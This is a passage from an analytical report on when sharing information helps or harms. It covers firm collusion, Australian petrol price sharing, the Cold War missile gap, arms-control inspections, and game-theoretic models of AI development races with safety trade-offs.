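Under price competition, a rival that sees a firm cut its costs lowers its own price, so disclosure discourages firms from investing in cost cuts. In the earlier price market, with the same starting cost and the same expense for cutting it, mutual disclosure raises each firm's profit from 69.1 to 70.2 because costs and prices stay slightly higher, which hurts consumers. Jiang and Xiong also conclude that consumers may lose in this case.

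### How sharing helps firms collude

All the results so far assume that firms keep competing after they share information. Clarke's main concern was that they might not. Pooling information helps with two problems that firms face when they try to restrict output together. They must first agree on the state of the market, which is difficult if one thinks demand is shrinking by 5% and another thinks it is growing by 20%. They must also detect cheating, but a firm that sees an unexpectedly low price can't tell from the price alone whether demand is weak or a rival has secretly produced more than it promised.

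In the first example, two firms that both know the shock could agree to act as a monopoly. Together they would make 9 units when demand is strong and 3 when it is weak, and earn an average of 45, compared with 40 if they shared information and competed. Consumer surplus would fall to 22.5. Profits and consumer surplus add up to 77.5 without sharing, 80 if the firms share and compete, and 67.5 if they share and collude. Clarke called this a dilemma for society, because the information sharing that would do the most good under competition also makes a cartel easier to run.

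He concluded that if all the firms in such an industry volunteer to share information about demand, they probably expect to collude. This inference is sound only for the kind of market he studied. Firms that set prices, sell quite different products or share information about their costs may profit from sharing while still competing, so a regulator can't treat sharing alone as proof of a cartel.

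### Petrol prices in Australia

The best evidence on a real exchange comes from petrol retailers, which shared prices rather than estimates of demand or cost. Australia's five largest petrol retailers sent the price at each of their stations every 15 or 30 minutes to a platform run by an Australian company, Informed Sources. Each retailer could see the others' prices, but motorists couldn't. In 2014, Australia's competition regulator sued the company and the retailers, alleging that a retailer could use the platform to propose a price increase, watch whether rivals followed, and quickly withdraw the increase or punish the rivals if they didn't.

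Under the settlement, one of the five retailers left the platform. The company then collected that retailer's prices by hand, so the other four could still see every retailer's prices, while the one that had left could no longer follow its rivals closely. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that this weakened competition.

The 2023 draft by Byrne and colleagues estimates that the margin between price and cost rose by 5.9 cents a litre at the retailer that left and by 3.4 cents at the others, or roughly 50%. It also estimates that the retailer that left lost a third of its market share and that its daily profit rose by only 4%, while its rivals' profits rose by 38% to 77%. The settlement added an estimated A$33 million a year to the firms' combined profits.

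Byrne and colleagues attribute this to commitment. A retailer that can't follow its rivals' prices changes its own less often, so the others can count on a high price staying high. Commitment also raises prices in the price-setting duopoly above. Without any demand shock, both firms charge 8 and earn 64 if they choose at the same time. If firm 1 must fix its price first and firm 2 can see it, firm 1 charges 8.57 and firm 2 charges 8.14. Firm 1 sells less than before but earns 64.3, and firm 2 earns 66.3, so only the customers lose. The firm that sees its rival's choice gains more because prices are complements, whereas in the output game at the start of this report that firm lost.

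The evidence fits this account well. The retailer that left began changing its prices less often than its rivals and raised them more. But the study covers only one settlement, and its profit figures depend on a model of which stations drivers choose. Two of its authors had worked on the court case for the regulator, and a third had worked on it for the retailer 7-Eleven.

The original exchange may still have been harmful. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research, also presented by Byrne, on seven years of Melbourne prices. The research found that the retailers had used the platform to negotiate coordinated pricing, which raised margins by about 30%. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, warn that removing just one member of such a platform may not stop the coordination.

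### Competition law and shared pricing software

Competition law mostly targets the risk of collusion, so it focuses more on what firms exchange than on whether they compete on quantity or price. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an exchange of planned future prices as a restriction "by object", which means authorities need not prove that it affected the market. American courts generally weigh the harms of an exchange against its benefits unless it forms part of a price-fixing agreement. In December 2024, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they had issued in 2000.

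Firms can also share information indirectly by giving their data to the same pricing software. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using competing landlords' private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using such data when it recommends a rent, and would train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. Year-old data can still help a landlord estimate demand but is of little use for checking whether a rival has kept to an agreed rent.

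Some states have gone further. New York passed a law in October 2025 against software that coordinates rents between landlords. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers all industries. It bars firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends.

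## The missile gap: what secrecy and disclosure did between 1957 and 1962

Firms that compete on quantity may reveal their investments to make rivals back down. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to make the United States back down by boasting of missiles he did not have. Americans came to fear a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. By late 1961, American officials knew that the United States had more ICBMs and said so publicly. A year later, the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

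### Boasts and estimates

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957. On 4 October, it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* (2011) reports that he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. The rocket tested in 1957 was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the Soviets were waiting for a smaller successor.

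Senator John F. Kennedy warned in the Senate on August 14, 1958, that the most critical years of the missile gap would be 1960 to 1964. The table shows how American estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 changed.

| Date of estimate | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 | 200 |
| Later in 1960 | about 50 | about 200 |
| Summer 1961 | "a few" | 125 |
| September 1961 | 10 | about 50 |
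| Later CIA analysis | 4 | 4 |

The 1960 figures and the final count come from *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection that reprints an internal history by two of the agency's analysts. The summer figures come from a memorandum of 6 September 1961 in the State Department's published records. The last estimate comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified intelligence report. Later counts differ slightly. The CIA history gives four launchers in mid-1960, while the Arms Control Association says the Soviets had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of that year.

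American analysts had little direct evidence. In August 1959, a panel of missile experts noted that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since the previous November, instead of the 20 to 30 it had expected, and concluded that the Soviets were not on a crash programme. Roland Inlow of the CIA reckoned that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. The Air Force said American intelligence had missed the signs.

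Outsiders could infer less from Soviet silence than from the silence of a firm that could have disclosed weak demand, because the Soviet government hid almost everything, whether it showed strength or weakness.

American secrecy also made the alarm harder to calm. When senators questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, in January 1960, he would not explain how the agency knew about failed Soviet tests, because the sources were too sensitive.

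Historians disagree about how far ignorance explains the alarm. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, stresses the interests of people who wanted a larger military budget, a more aggressive foreign policy or a defeat for President Eisenhower's party. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he became president. The Arms Control Association notes that the Air Force and the Democrats both benefited from high estimates, but finds it hard to draw firm conclusions about their motives. Ignorance still mattered, because when estimates ranged from 50 to 200 missiles, anyone who wanted a build-up could cite the higher figure.

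After 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

### What the satellites found

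American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet ICBM test site in 1957, but they could not cover all the places where launchers might be. In August 1960, the first fully successful satellite in the CIA's CORONA programme produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September, American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They judged that this force threatened some American cities but posed only a limited threat to nuclear forces based in the United States.

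The new estimate reduced the fear that a surprise attack could destroy America's ability to retaliate. It came during the Berlin crisis, when Khrushchev was threatening Western access to the city. For a time, the Americans' knowledge was close to secret information, because the Soviets did not know how much the satellites had seen. But American officials had already disclosed part of it. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told WGBH that he and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap favoured the United States. McNamara told reporters this, which embarrassed the White House.

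The United States kept building ICBMs after learning the true Soviet numbers from the September 1961 estimate, so ignorance of those numbers cannot explain the continued build-up. By 1965, it had more than 1,000 ICBMs, most of them built after the estimate. Bird and Bird say the estimate gave officials a basis for planning weapons purchases more rationally in 1962 and 1963, so the force might have grown even larger without it.

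### The speech and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric told a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States would still have at least as much nuclear force after a surprise attack as the Soviets could use in that attack. Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, Gilpatric linked the speech to the Berlin dispute and to discussions with America's NATO allies.

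Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. The speech revealed to him and everyone else that the Americans knew it too, so his boasts lost their value. It also suggested that the Americans could locate his launchers, which were few and poorly protected, and might be able to destroy them in a first strike.

In May 1962, Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba. He was short of ICBMs, but according to the September 1961 estimate he had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. From Cuba, such missiles could reach American cities. The Soviets planned to put about 40 launchers there, some for longer-range missiles. This would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based launchers that could hit the United States, since according to the later CIA analysis there were only 38 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1962.

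It is uncertain whether the speech caused this decision. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, though he added that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. The United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961. Some historians put more weight on Berlin or on the American missiles in Turkey. Even if Gilpatric had said nothing, Khrushchev would have faced a much larger and faster-growing American force.

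*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* finds that the myth of the missile gap contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe. If those missiles helped provoke Khrushchev, then American ignorance before 1961 contributed to the crisis, as did the exposure of Soviet weakness afterwards.

Kennedy's advisers also disagreed about whether the missiles in Cuba altered the strategic balance. Prologue Magazine reports that McNamara thought they did not alter it at all, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they did. If McNamara was right, the gamble of placing them there could do more for Khrushchev's reputation than for his military position.

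### Sorting four races by gap and secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race as one of four illustrations of a model in which states racing for a dangerous technology can cut corners on safety. They theorize that a state will take fewer risks if it can see that it is far behind, but more if it can see that the race is close. The table shows how they classify the risk taken by the trailing state.

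| | Capabilities private | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Space race: high risk |
| Large gap | ICBM race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race fits the model poorly. The United States appears as the state that was behind, although it was ahead and believed otherwise, partly because of Soviet deception. The model doesn't account for bluffing. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviets had backed up their claims, but the Soviets could not have done so because the claims were false. Showing their real strength would have revealed that they were behind.

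In 1961, satellites and the speech made a large gap public. The table implies that this should have reduced risk, but the American build-up continued and the Cuban crisis followed. This does not refute the model, because its "risk" is the chance of an accident with a new technology, not the number of missiles or the chance of war. For the same reason, the build-up before 1961 is weak evidence for the model.

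The space race fits better. Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until Sputnik. A launch failed in December 1957, and the first American satellite reached orbit the following month. But Sputnik also added to the alarm about a missile gap, so the two cases are not independent.

South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy kept its rivals from responding. But the gap hardly looks small, because the two superpowers they name as South Africa's adversaries had thousands of weapons.

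Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil have not built nuclear weapons, although they have the technical ability. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the visible gap between these countries and the nuclear powers. But the access to civilian nuclear technology that the treaty gives them, or the risk of international retaliation if they began a weapons programme, could also explain their restraint.

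Four cases chosen to illustrate a model, one in each cell, can show that its logic is plausible, but they differ in too many other ways to show that secrecy and the size of the gap caused the outcomes. A proper test would need many races, selected without regard to outcome, with risk measured the same way in each.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the wartime race for the atomic bomb, which resembles the missile race more closely. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Yet the American project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In both races, ignorance of a rival's weakness helped start an effort that continued after people learned the truth.

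### Why states keep each other guessing

Khrushchev might have calmed the Americans by showing them how few missiles he had. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) explains why a state may prefer not to. In its models, two states start with no private information, invest in arms and then bargain, and they go to war if the bargaining fails. Each state in these models has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

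It is hard for a state to keep its rival certain that it has armed. If the rival made concessions because it was certain, the state could save money by secretly not arming, so the rival would no longer have reason to be certain. Khrushchev tried to get such concessions by boasting about missiles without paying to build them.

Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that leaders have often found inexpensive and credible ways to reveal strength, but argues that both strong and weak states may still hide what they have. These arguments identify reasons for secrecy but don't measure how many wars it has caused.

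### Inspections that reveal too much

Secrecy about arming can cause a war if a rival attacks out of fear. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a model he developed with Alexandre Debs in which peace always prevails if decisions to arm are perfectly transparent. A state will not begin a dangerous build-up if it knows its rivals would see it and attack. This raises the question of why states don't let each other's inspectors in.

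Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors checking whether a state is keeping its promises may also learn where its forces are and how to attack them. A workable agreement therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 10 to each side. A state that cheats gets 16 if it escapes detection and 4 if it doesn't, so it will comply only if inspectors would catch it at least half the time. But the other state can use what the inspectors learn to plan an attack. If an attack is worth 6 without inspections, and its value rises linearly with the detection rate to 11 when inspections are perfect, the other state will keep the agreement only if the detection rate is no more than 80%. Any rate between 50% and 80% therefore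 prevents both cheating and attack. If an attack is instead worth 16 when inspections are perfect, the limit falls to 40%, and no detection rate prevents both.

If satellites can detect cheating 60% of the time without any inspectors, cheating is worth only 8.8 on average and an attack is still worth 6, so both sides will keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964. Satellites, which had exposed Khrushchev's bluff, later made missile silos easier to monitor, and this helped both sides agree to limit their weapons in SALT I in 1972.

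Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which spies could easily count, but not their armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his security. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but refusing to disclose is good evidence of guilt only when an innocent party would have no reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam had a reason, because he feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. They note that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

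The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control possible.

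Better-designed inspections can also ease the conflict between transparency and security. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two countries' 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether each missile that left was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the others.

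## AI race models in which knowing a rival's capability raises or lowers risk

The model that Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated with the missile race extends an earlier model of a race to build AI. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI system and can get there sooner by skimping on safety. In their model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the race and concluded that teams are often safer if they know each other's capabilities.

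### The race

Two teams compete, each with a randomly assigned capability *x* that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is *x* − *s*, so more safety lowers performance. In the original model, the better performer always wins. The winner's system works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, regardless of the loser's, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both teams.

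A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures enmity. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The spread μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions overtakes any rival that keeps all of its own. If μ is 3, many rivals are too far ahead to catch this way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, interprets μ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe.

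Emery-Xu and colleagues let the worse performer win sometimes. In their version, a team whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)).

Here *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, each side has an equal chance of winning. A side with a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time if *m* is 5 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

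Both papers compare three information structures. With no information, teams don't even know their own capability. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, each also knows its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the no-information case was close to the truth, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

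### How much safety each team chooses

The equilibrium is easiest to find when the better performer always wins. In each case, a team weighs the extra chance of winning against the extra risk of disaster if it wins.

With no information, both teams choose the same safety *s* and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − η)*s*, so the extra chance brings a gain of η*s* × ε/μ. But its system is now more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/2. The two are equal when

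*s* = μ / (2η).

With private information, a team's safety depends on its own capability. Suppose safety is some fraction *c* of capability. Stronger teams then still perform better, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability *x*/μ, and cutting safety by ε costs it ε*x*/μ. The cut lets it overtake slightly stronger rivals. These rivals spend part of their advantage on safety, so their performance is only 1 − *c* times as far ahead as their capability. The cut therefore overtakes every rival up to ε/(1 − *c*) more capable, for a gain of η*cx* × ε/[(1 − *c*)μ]. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *c* = 1/(1 + η), and so

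*s* = *x* / (1 + η).

With public information, only the gap between the teams matters. If the stronger team wins with safety *s*, the weaker one expects (1 − η)*s*. To win instead, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below *s* minus the gap. This is worth doing only if *s* − gap is more than (1 − η)*s*, or in other words if *s* is more than gap/η. The stronger team therefore chooses

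*s* = gap / η,

which is as much safety as it can afford without tempting its rival to overtake it. In all three cases safety cannot exceed 1, so a formula that gives a higher number means full safety.

The difference between private and public information shows up clearly in particular pairs of teams. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

| Stronger team's capability | Weaker team's capability | Chance of disaster, private information | Chance of disaster, public information |
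|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 47% | 0% |

Under private information, the stronger team cannot tell whether its rival is close or far behind, so it behaves the same way in both cases. Under public information, it takes much more risk if the rival is close and none if the rival is far behind. Whether disclosure raises or lowers the average risk depends on how likely teams are to discover each case and how much each discovery changes their behavior.

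### Why the answer depends on the spread of capabilities

The overall risk is the average over all possible pairs. With no information, it is 1 − μ/(2η) if μ is below 2η, and zero otherwise. With private information, it is 1 − 2μ/[3(1 + η)] if μ is at most 1 + η, and (1 + η)²/(3μ²) if μ is larger. With public information, it is 1 − μ/(3η) if μ is at most η, and η/μ − η²/(3μ²) if μ is larger. The table again uses an enmity of 0.9.

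| Spread μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Telling the teams each other's capabilities slightly lowers the risk when those capabilities are close together, but raises it when they are spread out, doubling it at μ = 3.

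A wider spread of capabilities lowers the risk under public information, because the teams are more likely to be far apart, but it lowers the risk under private information even faster. Under private information, a winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance that both capabilities are below 0.5 falls from 25% when μ is 1 to 7% when μ is 1.9. Under public information, a winner takes large risks whenever its rival is close behind, however strong they both are. The chance that the gap is below 0.5 falls only from 75% to 46% over the same range.

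Private information is always at least as dangerous as no information. At μ = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of 0.53 when it knows its own capability, compared with 0.56 when it doesn't. Stronger teams give up part of their lead to be safer, which brings the teams' performances closer together. A small cut in safety therefore lets a team overtake about twice as many rivals as it would if everyone were equally careful.

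More information also leaves the teams worse off. The winner and the loser share a total payoff of 2 − η if the system works, so each team's expected payoff is (1 − risk) × (1 − η/2). At μ = 1.9, each expects 0.55 with no information, 0.37 with private information and 0.33 with public information. Public information therefore has a value of −0.22 to each team, compared with no information. As in the fishers' game, both would like an arrangement that kept them ignorant.

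The comparison also depends on enmity. When enmity is 1, public and private information are equally dangerous if μ is at most 1, and public information is more dangerous if μ is larger. When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1.5, public information is safer, with a risk of 0.30 compared with 0.33 for private information. Armstrong and colleagues had already noticed that sharing could be safer when both enmity and the spread of capabilities are low. They suggested encouraging teams to share what they know in such cases and to keep it secret in others, but warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

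Emery-Xu and colleagues' published condition for when public information is more dangerous in a fully decisive race contains an error. It requires μ to exceed [(1 + η)³ + η²]/(3η), which is 2.84 when enmity (η) is 0.9, but by their own formulas public information is already more dangerous at μ = 1.9. The cube should be a square, and even the corrected condition holds only if μ is at least 1 + η. When enmity is 0.9, the true crossing point is about μ = 1.44.

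Armstrong and colleagues also model races with more than two teams. Extra teams raise the risk under public information, never lower it when teams know nothing, and can raise or lower it under private information. With enmity at 0.5 and private information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72 if μ is 1. If μ is 4, it lowers the risk slightly, from 0.047 to 0.040, because a weak team is very unlikely to beat four others. With public information and the same enmity and μ of 4, the risk rises from 0.12 to 0.27, because the leader is more likely to have someone close behind.

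### What happens when luck matters

In most real races, the best performer isn't certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risk at different levels of decisiveness (*m*), with enmity set at 0.9 and μ at 1.44. They report that private information is more dangerous when *m* is below 6 and public information is more dangerous when it is above 6. When *m* is close to 0, teams take no risks in any of the three cases, because cutting corners hardly helps them win.

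In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that revealing capabilities is better than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive. They see this as a reason to be open while a technology is early and uncertain. They also point out that leading AI labs regularly published their results and still invested in safety, which the original model doesn't predict.

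Their explanation is that the safety choices of evenly matched teams depend strongly on how much luck affects the race. If two teams know that they are equally capable and one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. Each team weighs this gain against the added risk, and both choose a safety level of 2/(η*m*), where η is their enmity. In a fully decisive race they take no precautions at all. With an enmity of 0.9, each chooses a safety level of 0.37 if *m* is 6, and both are fully safe if *m* is below about 2.2.

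Luck has the opposite effect on teams that know they are far apart. The table compares a fully decisive race with one in which *m* is 6, both with public information and an enmity of 0.9.

| Gap in capability | Risk, fully decisive race | Risk, *m* = 6 | Weaker team's safety, *m* = 6 | Weaker team's chance of winning, *m* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 31% |
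| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 20% |

A team that knows it is well behind has little to lose by skimping on safety. That doesn't matter if the team can never win, but it adds to the danger when luck gives the team a one-in-five chance of winning.

The reported switch at *m* = 6 also has a problem. The paper's formula for private information calculates a team's chance of winning by comparing capabilities, whereas the game compares performances. This makes no difference in a fully decisive race, because the stronger team also performs better. But performances are closer together than capabilities, so when luck matters the formula overstates what a team gains by cutting safety. Teams would do better by being more careful than the formula predicts, so the choices it gives are not an equilibrium.

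The table shows the results of solving the game directly instead. The solution is approximate because it divides capability into five levels, but the differences are larger than the likely error.

| Spread and decisiveness | Private information, paper's formula | Private information, solved directly | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1.44, *m* = 4 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| μ = 1.44, *m* = 6 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
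| μ = 1, *m* = 6 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The paper's formula gives almost the same risk under private and public information at *m* = 6, which matches the switch the paper reports. In the direct solution, public information is more dangerous in all three rows. At μ = 1, decisiveness reverses the ranking in the opposite direction from the paper's switch. Public information is slightly safer in a fully decisive race (0.63 against 0.65) and more dangerous when *m* is 6.

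These are only three combinations of numbers, and public information may be safer at others. But these three are enough to undermine the general advice that developers should reveal their capabilities while a race is still uncertain. The faulty formula doesn't affect the results for fully decisive races, or the basic point that disclosure calms rivals who are far apart in capability and alarms those who are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

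### When the loser's safety matters too

In both models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster, which is unrealistic if a team that is behind also runs dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the two teams' choices.

The teams then choose less safety, because each suffers the whole performance loss from its own precautions but controls only part of the result. Suppose the race is fully decisive, enmity is 0.9, and the two teams' choices count equally. With no information, the risk rises from 0.44 to 0.69 at μ = 1. At μ = 1.9 it rises from zero to 0.42, so ignorance no longer makes the race safe. In simulations of the public case, the risk also rises as the loser's choice counts for more.

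If only the winner's safety choices affect the risk, the danger under private information comes from weak teams that happen to win. Strong teams also have a reason to skimp on safety if the loser's choices matter too. In that case, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers should focus more on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with them.

### What the model leaves out

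Each team in the model chooses once, at the same time as its rival, and can't revise its choice. It can't slow down to see whether its rival will do the same, or speed up if the rival doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) draw this contrast with their own model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms adjust their speed continuously and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back together.

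The teams also have no say in whether their capabilities are public, and everyone knows which case applies. In practice, a developer that is far ahead might want to prove it, since its rival would then give up and it could be safe without risking its lead. One with a narrow lead might prefer to say nothing. But rivals may draw conclusions from silence, as with the firm that could prove demand was weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention voluntary disclosure and espionage as subjects for later work.

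The model also assumes that decisiveness is common knowledge. If a team thinks its rival believes the race is highly decisive, it may expect the rival to cut corners and so cut corners itself, even if it believes that luck will settle the outcome. A public claim that progress is now rapid and predictable could therefore raise the risk without revealing anything about any team's capability.

Finally, budgets are fixed and nobody can decline to race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide resources between speed and safety. They find that more resources per firm always bring the technology sooner, but raise the risk of catastrophe on one side of a critical market size and lower it on the other. Above that size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

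### An experiment with people in a race

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest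 received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players received half that each.

Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows what a player can expect to earn by making the same choice in every round, and how often the participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

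| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | Observed Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, choosing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who must stick to one choice does best by matching the rival, and both players earn far more if both choose Safe. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, though, people chose Unsafe more than half the time.

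Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other groups.

The more interesting findings come from unplanned analyses. In a regression on all choices after the first round, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Part of this may reflect differences between pairs, since some pairs played more recklessly than others throughout. In a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the effect for players who had just chosen Safe falls by more than half and is just short of statistical significance.

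The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result is barely significant and disappears in a slightly different version of the regression. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. Choices also depend on the whole history of the race, so none of these figures isolates the effect of a single move.

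The experiment provides some evidence of a kind of response that the one-shot models leave out, since people appear to act more recklessly when they can see a rival being reckless. It does not test whether disclosure makes a race safer, because every player saw the rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk. All players also started with the same capability.

The experiment also leaves out the shared disaster of the race models, in which a reckless winner harms both teams. In the experiment, a winner's setback takes no points from the loser, so a player can do better by finishing just behind. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player at the 90% level can choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on. This player finishes half a step behind, avoids the risk entirely and earns 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 for a player who ties. Real developers could not protect themselves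 from a catastrophe by coming second.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and found no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond differently to a rival's moves or to being behind. Some could state the rules but failed to track the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs, so their choices are poor evidence of how a developer would weigh safety against speed.

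## Safety warnings that also tell rivals about progress

Unlike the teams in the race models, a real developer can often choose what its rivals learn. If it finds that its own system is dangerous and warns people, they can protect themselves, but competitors may also work out how far ahead it is.

### The Mythos Preview warning

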